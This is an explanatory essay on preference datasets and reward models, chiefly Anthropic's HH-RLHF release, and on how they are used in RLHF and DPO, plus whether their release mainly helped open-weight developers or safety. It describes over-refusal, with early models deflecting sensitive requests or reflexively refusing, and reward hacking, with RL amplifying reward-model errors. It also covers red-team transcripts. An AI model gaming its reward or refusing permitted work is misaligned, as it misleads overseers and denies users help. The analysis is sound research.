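# Preference Datasets and Reward Models Released by Safety Researchers, and Their Use in Open-Weight Chat Models

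## How preference data and reward models turn a text predictor into an assistant

A preference dataset records judgements about which of two answers to the same request is better. AI developers use these judgements to turn a language model that merely continues text into one that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. The AI company Anthropic published one such dataset, the helpful-harmless (HH) dataset, in April 2022. Other groups later released more datasets, along with reward models, which are trained on the judgements to score new answers automatically. Developers of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and train further) used this material to build chat assistants. Judging whether the releases are a service to safety research or ready-made material for building assistants requires knowing where each piece fits in training.

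### From base model to imitation

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Given the line "What is the capital of Peru?", it may continue with the answer or with more quiz questions, since web pages contain both patterns. Post-training is all the training after text prediction that shapes how the model behaves.

The usual first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers gather requests with good example answers and train the model to imitate them. They put every conversation into a fixed layout, with special markers at the start and end of each speaker's turn. They count errors only on the assistant's words, so the model learns to respond rather than to ask. In *Lecture 2* of a course on post-training, Nathan Lambert estimates that soon after ChatGPT appeared, about 10,000 good human-written examples could produce a state-of-the-art result, and that about a million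 prompts now suffice for an excellent starting point for the later stages.

SFT can turn a base model into a usable assistant without any preference judgements in this stage. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open post-training recipe from Amazon, applied SFT to the public base model GLM-4.5-Air-Base, using nine million examples. Before any further training, the resulting model scored 88.3 on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, against 83.0 for the finished assistant released by the base model's developer. Any estimate of what preference data contributes therefore has to use the SFT model as its baseline.

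The later stages also depend on SFT because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows some of the time. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on post-training, gives the example of a model learning to issue search queries. At first every query was malformed and failed the same check, so all of them received the same reward and the model had no signal for improvement. After a short SFT pass on a few hundred well-formed examples, some queries passed, and reinforcement learning could reinforce the successful ones without any change to the reward.

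In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) started with a model trained to respond as though sample dialogues with a good assistant came before every conversation. This replaced the usual SFT stage, and they used preference data for the rest of the training.

### Collecting preference pairs

People find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, so preference datasets record comparisons. Each preference pair contains a prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. At Anthropic, crowdworkers chatted with the company's models and picked one of two candidate replies at each of the assistant's turns. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. Workers could also indicate how strongly they preferred a reply, but Bai and colleagues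 used these ratings only to drop the weakest preferences and treated every other comparison as a simple win or loss.

In preference data, "chosen" means only that an answer is better than the alternative. Lambert notes in the textbook chapter *Preference Data* that both answers may be correct, or both wrong, and a model can still learn from the comparison. He also describes a contract of roughly $500,000 for human preference data as small, so newcomers often use AI feedback, meaning preference labels produced by a language model, or someone else's reward model.

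### The reward model and its ranking loss

Human judges cannot score every answer a model produces during training, so developers train a reward model, which Anthropic calls a preference model, to score answers in their place. It is usually a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number after the model has processed the whole prompt and answer.

Training relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the probability of a judge picking one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts that difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Writing $r$ for the score, $x$ for the prompt, $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the loss for a single pair is

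$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected answer 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that a person would prefer the chosen answer. The loss is $-\log 0.69$, or about 0.37. If the two scores were swapped, the prediction would fall to 31% and the loss would rise to about 1.17. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss over all pairs, and pairs scored in the wrong order have the most influence on the adjustment.

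A reward model's scores are meaningful only for comparing answers to the same prompt. Adding ten points to the scores of two answers would not change the predicted preference between them, so a score of 1.2 is neither good nor bad in itself.

### Reinforcement learning against the reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes its own answers to prompts, and the reward model scores them. An algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This stage needs prompts and a reward model, but not the stored answers from the preference pairs. Bai and colleagues used 137,000 prompts from their preference data and had a language model write another 369,000.

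The objective has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model it started from. The first term is the average reward. The second penalizes the model for differing from the frozen copy. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much the two models' probabilities over answers differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

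*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those in its training data, and without the penalty the assistant can end up producing only a few high-scoring replies.

An example from Bai and colleagues shows the first danger. One answer to a question about US presidential elections admits ignorance, while the other gives a fluent explanation with subtle errors, and the reward models scored the erroneous one much higher. Reinforcement learning amplifies such mistakes because they are rewarded. To measure the problem, the team split its preference data in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and ran reinforcement learning against only one of them. The two reward models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training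 gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that the assistant's scores were rising without its answers improving.

The penalty's practical effect is less clear. Bai and colleagues suspected that it was unnecessary. They set its coefficient to 0.001, and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty came to less than 0.1 points of reward.

A reward need not come from a learned model. When a program can check the answer, as with a maths result or code that must pass tests, developers increasingly use that check as the reward. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says a learned reward model would only have added noise, because every prompt in that model's reinforcement learning data had a clear programmatic test. Chang and colleagues combine both approaches in an eight-stage pipeline, with RLHF last because its reward is the easiest to game. That final stage raised the model's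 win rate on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, a chat benchmark, from 38.6% to 53.0%. Developers therefore now use preference data mostly to improve open-ended answers, which no program can mark.

### Direct preference optimization

RLHF is awkward to run because it involves several large models at once and constant sampling of new answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or sampling.

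The trick is algebraic. For any reward function, mathematicians can write down which model would maximise the RLHF objective. Rafailov and colleagues turned that equation around, so that any model implies a reward function of its own. The implied reward of an answer is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more likely the model makes it than the starting model did, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since the ranking loss uses only the difference between two scores for one prompt, the extra term cancels. What remains is the same ranking loss with implied rewards in place of learned scores:

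$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero, the predicted preference is 50%, and the loss is about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the predicted preference rises only to about 53% and the loss falls to about 0.63. The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, and $\beta$ determines how much the probabilities must change to reduce it by a given amount.

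In tests on models of up to six billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as RLHF with PPO for controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue. DPO appeals to developers with a downloaded dataset because it needs only a file of pairs and a starting model. But its mathematics assumes that the starting model wrote the answers in the pairs, which is false for most public data. When the original model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first running SFT on the chosen answers, which brings the starting model closer to the one that produced the data.

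### Other uses of a reward model

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection, in which a developer samples N answers to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the top one. This leaves the language model unchanged, but each reply takes N times as much computation to generate. Bai and colleagues mostly used 16 samples. If the developer then fine-tunes the model on the winning answers, the procedure becomes rejection sampling, which Lambert recommends in his lecture as a strong baseline to try before full reinforcement learning.

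A reward model can also filter or build training data. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) used an open reward model from Skywork to score and rank five answers to each prompt, then built DPO datasets of controlled quality.

Finally, reward models can rank assistants. Bai and colleagues convert reward scores to the Elo scale used in chess, with one point of reward worth about 174 Elo points. The 0.8-point gap in the worked example is about 139 Elo, which again means a 69% win rate. This method works badly for an assistant trained against the same reward model. When crowdworkers compared Anthropic's RLHF models, the resulting Elo scores did not match the reward models' predictions.

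### Why it matters which model wrote the answers

On-policy data consists of preference pairs whose answers come from the model being trained or a close relative. In a pair from an older, weaker model, one answer may be wrong and the other vague. A better assistant would write neither, so learning to prefer the vague answer does little to help it choose between the competent drafts it does write. Reward models have the same problem, because an improving assistant soon writes answers unlike anything in their training data.

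Bai and colleagues tested this with two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. The first came mostly from Anthropic's initial model. The second mixed equal parts of that data, data from best-of-N selection, and fresh data from models already trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mixture. The experiment is good but has one weakness. The crowdworkers probably improved during the project, so the newer labels may have been better as well as fresher. The team acknowledges this problem for its fresh-data programme in general.

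*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) also shows theoretically that, with enough data per round, each round of on-policy training produces a model whose samples cover the good answers better, which reduces the error in the next round. A model trained only on fixed pairs from the starting model doesn't get this compounding improvement and can need far more data.

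On-policy data helps more when the dataset's chosen answers are good. Pan and colleagues replaced a tenth of their data with pairs whose rejected answers came from the model being trained. The score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with high-quality chosen answers, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 with poor ones. Doubling the on-policy share to a fifth did not raise either score further.

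Pairs from other models can also work well. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) argues that a model can learn more from the contrast between two answers than from either answer alone. In its experiments, DPO on answers from small, weak models matched the results of the much more expensive preference data from Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe, scoring 0.4 points higher on average. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a more recent open model, describes a DPO stage based on this idea. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports less encouraging results, with average changes ranging from a loss of 0.1 to a gain of 0.8 percentage points when a single pair of models generates the answers.

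Pan and colleagues also found that the quality of the chosen answers matters far more than their contrast with the rejected ones, which is in tension with delta learning. The choice of benchmark may explain part of this. Their largest differences, of seven to nine points, appeared on AlpacaEval 2, while the other benchmarks moved by roughly one to three. On balance, on-policy data seems to be an advantage but not a requirement. An old public dataset can still improve a model, though probably by less than fresh data of the same quality would.

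### A method, a dataset and a trained reward model

A developer that builds assistants after the leading laboratories and uses what they publish (a "follower") can get three things from a release.

A method is a procedure such as the ranking loss, the RLHF objective or DPO. Anyone can copy a method from a paper, and it does not become outdated the way data does, but they still have to find prompts, answers and judgements to use with it.

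Other developers can train a reward model on a preference dataset's pairs of answers, use the pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), use the chosen answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or keep only the prompts. The dataset is limited by the abilities of the model that wrote the answers and the tastes of the people who judged them.

A trained reward model saves the most labour, because someone else has already turned the judgements into scores, but it transfers less reliably than one might expect. In *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 models and found that benchmark scores predicted best-of-16 results well, with a correlation of 0.87. The scores were a less reliable guide to reinforcement learning results. When the team trained one SFT model with 17 different reward models, decent reward models from the same model line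 as the SFT model raised its average score from 54.1 to around 60, about what DPO achieved with the same preference data. High-scoring reward models built from a different starting model often brought no improvement. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to retrain a good reward model on their own model using its published recipe, instead of downloading the finished one. Even a better reward model may bring only small gains. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found that larger reward models, and ones trained on more data, picked better answers in best-of-16 selection but produced surprisingly small improvements when used for PPO.

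The training method, reward model and prompts can come from three different sources. For the RLHF stage of Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues used a published method, an open Skywork reward model, and prompts from the HH dataset. They did not use the dataset's chosen and rejected labels, which record the crowdworkers' judgements, but a list of models that "used Anthropic's preference data" could still include Rufus-Air.

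## What safety researchers released and the reasons they gave

Paid crowdworkers wrote the human side of each conversation in Anthropic's HH dataset and judged the replies, which came from the company's own unreleased language models. Bai and colleagues published the helpful comparisons with their paper in April 2022 and promised to release the harmless ones later. They also argued that other AI developers should publish such data, and that sharing it doesn't carry the kind of risk that sharing a language model does. How the dataset was built matters to both arguments because it determines what developers can learn from the comparisons and what can go wrong.

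### The people and models behind the HH dataset

Anthropic hired the US-based crowdworkers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and the freelancing site Upwork. Early in the project, roughly 20 of them produced about 80% of the data. Anthropic vetted workers by how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were, but did not check whether they picked the same answers its researchers would have. In a later check, workers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. That figure comes from about 320 comparisons, which the team suspected were unusually hard.

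Agreement was higher at OpenAI. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) coached their labellers closely and reached 77% agreement on which of two summaries was better. Summaries are probably easier to compare than open-ended conversations, which may explain part of the gap between OpenAI's labellers and Anthropic's. Still, models trained on the HH dataset are trained on noisy judgements.

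Workers did one of two tasks. For the helpful half, they asked the model for help with any text-based task, such as answering a question, editing a document or making a decision, and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmless half, they red-teamed the model, deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour, and picked the more harmful reply. Anthropic mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It told them that lying isn't helpful, but workers rarely checked facts and often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work.

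The data came in three tranches, which differ in the model that answered:

| Tranche | Model that answered | Helpful pairs | Harmless pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Anthropic's initial assistant, before any preference training | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection-sampled | The initial assistant, with a reward model picking the best of (usually) 16 answers | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | A succession of RLHF models, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | none |
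| Total | | 118,000 | 44,000 |

Nearly all the answers came from models with 52 billion parameters. During the online phase, Upwork workers could also rewrite a reply, and the rewrite was then paired with the original. Such pairs make up less than a tenth of the online data.

Helpful pairs make up about 73% of the total. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, measured the same share in the public download, which suggests that the download includes all three tranches. The harmless part is much weaker than the helpful part, since almost all of its answers come from the initial assistant and none from the RLHF models. Users of the data don't necessarily take all of it. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a comparison of human and AI feedback, describes a helpful set and a harmless set of just over 40,000 training pairs each, about the size of the base tranche alone.

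### What happens when workers pick the worse answer

The conversation continued from whichever reply the worker picked, so helpful conversations tended to improve as they went on, while red-teaming conversations tended to get worse. If a worker asks for help with a bank robbery and one of the two replies goes along with it, the worker picks that reply, and both replies at the next turn come from a model that has already agreed to help. In training, the reply the worker passed over counts as the better one, but it may be better only because it gives less useful help with the robbery.

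Bai and colleagues warn about this in a footnote and explain it later in the paper. Beyond the first turn, their training data had no examples of sophisticated replies to harmful requests, so it showed the models what to avoid but gave little guidance on what to do instead. A model can score very well on such data by replying "I can't answer that", which is much easier to learn than being helpful. The team would have preferred a model, which they nicknamed a "hostage negotiator", that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the person out of it.

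Earlier in the project, many of the RLHF models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. This is a form of over-refusal, in which a model refuses or deflects a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. When the team scored one such model separately on helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, its harmlessness scores were near the top of the range found in the data, while its helpfulness scores could still improve. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning partly fixed the problem.

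Anthropic had workers pick the more harmful reply because it was also studying how assistants fail and wanted workers to be able to trick the models fully. In early trials, workers who had to provoke bad behaviour and then pick the least harmful reply sometimes got confused and made errors. Bai and colleagues nonetheless advise anyone who mainly wants a harmless assistant to have workers pick the better reply.

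The two halves also conflict. A reward model trained only on helpful pairs did much worse than chance at ranking harmless pairs, and the reverse was also true. Larger reward models were less sensitive to the mixture. When the team gave harmless pairs ten times their normal weight, accuracy on helpful pairs fell by 7.4% for the smallest reward model but only 1.5% for the largest. Because the halves are separate, another developer can leave one out. Bai and colleagues found that assistants trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful behaviour than those trained on both.

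### The licence and the warning

AIKosh, the Indian government's dataset catalogue, lists *Anthropic HH-RLHF* under the MIT licence. This licence is among the most permissive for software and lets anyone copy, change and sell the material as long as they keep the copyright notice.

In the dataset card, the description that accompanies the download, Anthropic says the pairs are for training reward models to use in RLHF. It warns against using them for supervised training of dialogue agents, which it expects would produce harmful models. The MIT licence does not require users to follow this warning.

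The warning against SFT makes sense for the harmless half of the data, where both answers in a pair can be bad. A reward model can still learn from such a pair, but SFT trains a model to copy the chosen answer. Chehbouni and colleagues later judged about 44% of the chosen harmless answers in their sample to be harmful in themselves. The warning creates a problem for DPO users. Because Anthropic has never released the models that wrote the answers, the recommended first step is SFT on the chosen ones, which Anthropic advises against.

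### Red-team transcripts and OpenAI's comparisons

In August 2022 Anthropic added a second kind of data to the same repository, releasing 38,961 transcripts of attempts by 324 crowdworkers to make assistants misbehave. The transcripts, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022), are whole conversations, not preference pairs. Each comes with the worker's rating of how successful the attack was, from 0 to 4, and an automatic harmlessness score. Nearly half of the attacks (17,739) targeted a 52-billion-parameter model with no safety training beyond a prompt. Anthropic used the workers' choices in those conversations to help train the harmlessness reward model, which it didn't release.

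The transcripts also cover models with several kinds of safety training, at three sizes. Larger RLHF models were harder to attack, while the other kinds showed no clear trend with size. Ganguli and colleagues intended the data for research, especially on making models less harmful, and suggested using it to build harmfulness classifiers and to automate red teaming.

OpenAI had published preference data earlier, for narrower tasks. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, motivated partly by longer-term concerns about AI systems that don't do what people want. Training with such data also made models more useful. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only by imitation. *WebGPT* (2021) describes an OpenAI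 model that answers questions by browsing the web, and came with 19,578 comparisons. Each contains a question, two answers with the passages they quote, and a preference score between −1 and 1.

Several well-known open preference datasets came from groups other than safety teams. Researchers at Stanford University built SHP (Stanford Human Preferences) from Reddit users' votes on one another's comments. Anthropic had already used similar data, training its reward models on comparisons drawn from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before training them on HH data. OpenAssistant was a volunteer project, organised by the open-data group LAION, whose contributors wrote and ranked conversations. Academics in China led the work on UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated answers from many models, and the chipmaker Nvidia paid people to rate answers for HelpSteer. So a developer's use of public preference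 data doesn't necessarily mean that it used a safety team's release.

### The argument for a public good

In a section titled "Alignment Data as a Public Good", Bai and colleagues give their reasons for publishing. They use "alignment data" to mean data that teaches a model how people want it to behave. Some premises of their argument are stronger than others.

The team let crowdworkers' common sense determine how assistants should behave for the purposes of research, but did not think researchers alone should decide this for deployed products. They suggested that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could create a high-quality preference dataset and give a wider set of people a say. Outsiders would struggle to do this without knowing what useful data looks like, and they can learn this from a public example. This seems right, although a few thousand pairs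 and a good description would serve that purpose about as well as 162,000 pairs.

The next premise is reproducibility. As AI systems grow more powerful, mistakes and misunderstandings about them do more harm, so the field needs many people who can test systems for themselves. They can't do so if each organisation keeps what it knows about alignment to itself, and Bai and colleagues call data the easiest thing to share. Because OpenAI had published its summarisation comparisons, for example, they could mix them with the HH data, and they found that large reward models handled the combination as well as either dataset alone. However, Anthropic did not release the language models or reward models, so outsiders can inspect the labels and train new models on them but can't repeat the original experiments.

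A third premise concerns a "safety commons", the paper's term for shared safety knowledge that companies keep separate from their commercial assets. Companies often gather preference data from their users and may cite privacy as a reason not to publish it. Bai and colleagues accept that this is a real difficulty and propose developing alignment datasets separately from commercial data, as Anthropic did by paying crowdworkers. The drawback is that the data reflects what a small group of paid workers thought to ask rather than what users want from an assistant.

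The last step in the argument is that if alignment becomes a commercial advantage that rivals can't easily copy, the rivals' assistants will be less safe and the overall level of safety may fall. This is plausible, but the same data also makes assistants more useful, so a company that shares it gives up some of its product's advantage too. Ganguli and colleagues estimate that the red-team data cost at least $60,000 for the crowdworkers, and at least ten times as much once engineering and computing are included. They list the expense as a reason to publish, since many researchers could never afford to collect such data, but publishing also saves that expense for any competitor who can use the data.

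### Whether alignment data can do harm

Bai and colleagues concede that language models can be used for harm, but say "no such argument can be made for alignment data". In the next section, on the wider impact of their work, they make such an argument themselves. They describe RLHF and preference modelling as dual-use, meaning they can be used for good or harm, and include censorship, fraud and misinformation among the harmful uses. They also observe that someone who can train a model to be harmless can "flip the sign" and train a harmful one.

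I don't think one can reconcile the two passages by saying that the first is about data and the second about techniques, because the labels in a preference dataset determine which responses the technique trains a model to favor.

The claim is therefore false in its absolute form and has to be replaced with a weaker one, that the harm from publishing is small compared with the benefit.

Anthropic moved to that weaker claim within four months. Ganguli and colleagues, many of them the same people, set out arguments for and against releasing the red-team transcripts. The first argument they listed against release was that people could use the data to train harmful models. They also noted that the transcripts might expose people to offensive content or reveal weaknesses in deployed systems. The team consulted academics and representatives of three companies that were deploying language models,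 who generally favoured release, and decided that the benefits to research outweighed the harm. They acknowledged that they had made the decision largely on their own, and wanted a neutral forum for such questions.

The weaker claim, that releasing a preference dataset may have added only modest danger, is easier to defend. Ganguli and colleagues cite GPT-4chan, a model that an independent researcher trained in 2022 on posts from a notoriously toxic message board, to show how easily someone can build a harmful model from public material. The same example shows that a person with that aim didn't need a preference dataset.

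### Better models as well as safer ones

A release could have unwelcome effects even if nobody deliberately misuses the data. For example, the data might speed up the development of capable assistants in general. The public-good argument doesn't cover this possibility, though the paper's results give reason to consider it.

Bai and colleagues tested their models on standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and reading. Without worked examples in the prompt, RLHF improved the large models (13 and 52 billion parameters) on every benchmark except a trivia test. With worked examples, the large models did about as well as before. Smaller models got worse, which the team calls an "alignment tax". Large models that had already been trained further on Python code also became better at programming after RLHF, although the preference data contained hardly any code. Crowdworkers preferred the final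 assistant's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, but the team cautions that many of the writers' prompts were easy.

Bai and colleagues present these results as good news for safety, because a company that loses nothing by aligning its models has no excuse not to. They also say there is little reason to deploy a model without such training. A developer with no interest in safety could see the same results as a reason to download the data.

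The team calls the gains from RLHF modest. On the programming test, putting a few examples in the original code model's prompt worked slightly better than RLHF, which suggests that the training mostly made existing abilities easier to use. The benchmark comparisons are also with raw language models, so supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone might have produced much of the same improvement.

Only models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters showed the alignment tax, and crowdworkers still preferred them to the versions without preference training. Part of the tax may come from the data, since 52-billion-parameter models wrote nearly all the answers and a much smaller model would rarely produce similar ones. Based on these results, a developer who trains a small open-weight model on the HH dataset could expect replies that people like better and somewhat lower benchmark scores.

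## Two claims about the releases and the evidence each needs

The training that made Anthropic's models less harmful also made them more useful, so its results fit two accounts of what the releases did. Safety researchers may have mainly given later developers a ready-made way to build usable assistants, or they may have mainly advanced safety. The accounts could both be partly true, since they conflict only over which effect was the main one. *The case for a negative alignment tax* describes a survey of over a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, about 65% of whom disagreed that advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals.

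### The premises

Claim A is that the releases mainly helped followers:

- A1. Followers used the released datasets and reward models to build assistants.
- A2. This material made their assistants more usable.
- A3. Followers could not soon have got the same benefit elsewhere.
- A4. The gain in safety was smaller than the help to followers.

Claim B is that the releases mainly advanced safety:

- B1. Open-weight models became less harmful because of the released data.
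- B2. Outside researchers learned things from the releases that they could not otherwise have learned.
- B3. The help to followers was small, or would have come anyway.

Claim A fails if any of its premises is false. Claim B is easier to support, because a large enough gain in either safer models or better research could be enough on its own. But B3 supports claim B less than it seems to, since followers may have got little help while safety gained even less, in which case the releases had little effect. Claim B therefore also needs a comparison between the two benefits, as claim A does in A4.

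Defenders and critics have to judge the releases against the same baseline, which is what would have happened without them. If developers would soon have found other safety data, a defender can't dismiss the help to followers because it was coming anyway and still give the HH dataset full credit for every safer model. Nor can a critic blame the releases in full for helping followers while dismissing the safety gains because they were coming anyway.

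Claim A becomes a criticism only with the further premise that helping followers did harm, for example by speeding up a race between developers. Someone who welcomes more open assistants could accept all of A1 to A4 and see the result as good. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) urges safety researchers to avoid advancing general capabilities, but says that capabilities are not bad in themselves.

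### Uptake and effect

Claim A1 requires only evidence of uptake, which is documented use of a released artifact by another developer, whatever its effect. Training reports and dataset lists can establish this. Claim A2 is about effect, and the best evidence for it is an experiment that further trains the same SFT model with and without the released material.

A list of models built with the HH dataset may include some, such as Rufus-Air, whose developers used only the prompts. It may also omit models whose developers downloaded a reward model without knowing that its training data included HH pairs.

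### The ingredient and the recipe

Bai and colleagues' paper describes a training method in which they believed only three steps were essential: collecting human feedback, training a reward model on it, and RLHF. The first step produced the HH dataset. Because they published both the method and the dataset, it is easy to credit the data with what the method achieved.

Method papers and datasets also help different people. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that a publication matters most to those in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the knowledge but couldn't discover it themselves. A strong scientific insight helps very capable groups that had nearly reached it. Code helps less capable groups, and trained model weights help those that can't afford the training. Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about misuse, but their reasoning also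 applies to developers who build on others' work. A company that can hire its own crowdworkers needs only the method paper, while a dataset matters more to a team with engineers but no labelling budget.

The same distinction matters for arguments about harm. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), a paper on alignment methods as tools for censorship, points out that whoever selects the preference data and the annotators can train a model to promote an ideology. It reports that China's internet regulator requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. This is good evidence that alignment data can serve censors, but much weaker evidence that the HH dataset does harm, because developers who write their own list of forbidden questions don't need preference data from Anthropic's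 crowdworkers.

### Safer products and better safety research

B1 concerns products, so it needs measurements of harmful answers. B2 concerns research, so it needs findings that depended on access to the data and that researchers couldn't have reached with the method paper and some other dataset. Either claim could hold without the other. A developer could train on the HH dataset and get a less harmful chatbot without producing any research findings. A researcher could use the data to show that a training method causes over-refusal, which improves safety research even though the model in the experiment is worse.

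Better safety scores are not enough to establish B1. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* compares a model that improves only on a safety measure with one that also improves in general capability. The second improvement has what the paper calls a "capabilities externality", and its effect on overall safety is unclear because greater capability can reduce some dangers and increase others. The paper cites Bai and colleagues' work as an example of preference training that has this side effect because users prefer smarter models. Bai and colleagues partly agree, writing that "behaving in an aligned fashion is just another capability".

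*Safetywashing* (2024) argues that if scores on a safety benchmark closely track general capability, they will probably rise as models improve, whether or not anyone works on safety. A convincing test of B1 would therefore compare a model trained on the HH dataset with an equally capable model trained on other data. It would also have to check for over-refusal.

Bai and colleagues define an aligned assistant as helpful, honest and harmless, so by their definition a model that edits documents better is also better aligned. That one improvement would then support both claims. Counting usability as help to followers and reductions in harm as safety avoids this double counting, though it departs from the definition Anthropic used.

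### Total and counterfactual effects

The total effect of a dataset is the difference between a model trained with it and one trained with nothing in its place. The counterfactual effect is the difference the release made, given that the developer might otherwise have found a substitute.

Suppose an assistant scores 60 on a usability test with the released data, but would score 55 with the next best dataset and 40 with no preference data. The total effect of the released data is 20 points, but its counterfactual effect is only 5. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its guide to appraising public spending, calls the 15 points that would have come anyway "deadweight" and the other 5 "additionality". It stresses that business as usual doesn't mean doing nothing, because people still pursue their aims by other means. Experiments that remove a dataset without replacing it measure the total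 effect, so they can support A2 but can't establish A3.

AMION Consulting's *The Additionality of Housing Supply Interventions* (2022), a study for the British government, also counts an outcome as additional if the intervention makes it happen earlier or on a larger scale. If the substitute dataset in the example came out ten months later, the release was worth 20 points for ten months and 5 points after that. How much those ten months matter depends on how fast the field is moving, which is why A3 says "soon". The study also subtracts displacement, meaning output lost elsewhere because of the intervention. A free dataset could have led another group to drop plans to collect its own, perhaps better, data.

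People who say that the HH dataset "contributed to" an assistant and people who say that it "made no difference" may both be right. Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* separates production, where one event helps bring about another, from dependence, where the later event would not have occurred without the earlier one. If a follower trained on HH pairs but would otherwise have used an equally good dataset, the pairs helped produce the assistant, but its quality did not depend on them. Philosophers call such cases preemption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about them led David Lewis to revise the best-known theory that defines causes by dependence.

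The counterfactual also has to specify which releases would not have happened. Followers would have had more options if Anthropic alone had withheld its data than if every safety team had, and more again if volunteer projects such as OpenAssistant had still gone ahead. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend that anyone deciding whether to publish ignore the argument that somebody else soon will, and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a sensible rule for that decision, but A3 and B3 are historical claims, so assessing them requires considering what other groups would have done. Researchers still dispute how soon others would have adopted RLHF itself.

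### Four thought experiments

A developer in 2022 with Bai and colleagues' paper but no preference data would have known the method, but would still have had to recruit crowdworkers, build an interface and supply a model good enough to be worth talking to. A rich company might have managed this within months, so the dataset would have saved it time and money, but a university group might never have managed it, so its whole project could have depended on the dataset. A3 can therefore be true of some followers and false of others, and we can infer little about the rest from evidence about the largest companies.

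A developer with the data but no method could run SFT on the chosen answers, which Anthropic warns against. It might also work out the ranking loss for itself, since the file marks one answer in each pair as better. Few later developers can have been in this position, because Stiennon and colleagues had published both a method and comparisons in 2020. Most still lacked suitable data for a general assistant.

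Together these two cases show why nobody can divide the credit between data and method. Suppose a model scores 40 with neither, 40 with the method alone, 45 with the data alone and 60 with both. Removing the data lowers the score by 20 points and removing the method lowers it by 15, which adds up to 35 points, although the whole gain was only 20. The *Green Book* makes the same point about a new railway, where assigning a share of the benefits to the signals is not credible because stations, track and signals only work together. One can still ask what would have happened without the data, given that the method was already public, and A3 needs an answer to that question.

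In the third case, Anthropic releases only the harmless half of its dataset. This looks like it would advance safety without helping followers, since a reward model trained only on harmless pairs ranked helpful answers worse than chance. If most of the safety gain came from the harmless pairs, publishing the helpful ones needs a separate justification. One possible justification is that researchers need both halves to study the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Another is that a model that deflects every awkward question won't make anyone safer if people don't use it.

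Even the harmless half could help followers commercially. A company that has held back a chatbot because it insults customers could sell it if training on this data stopped the insults. The same change would make the chatbot both less harmful and more usable, so no division of the dataset would separate the two effects.

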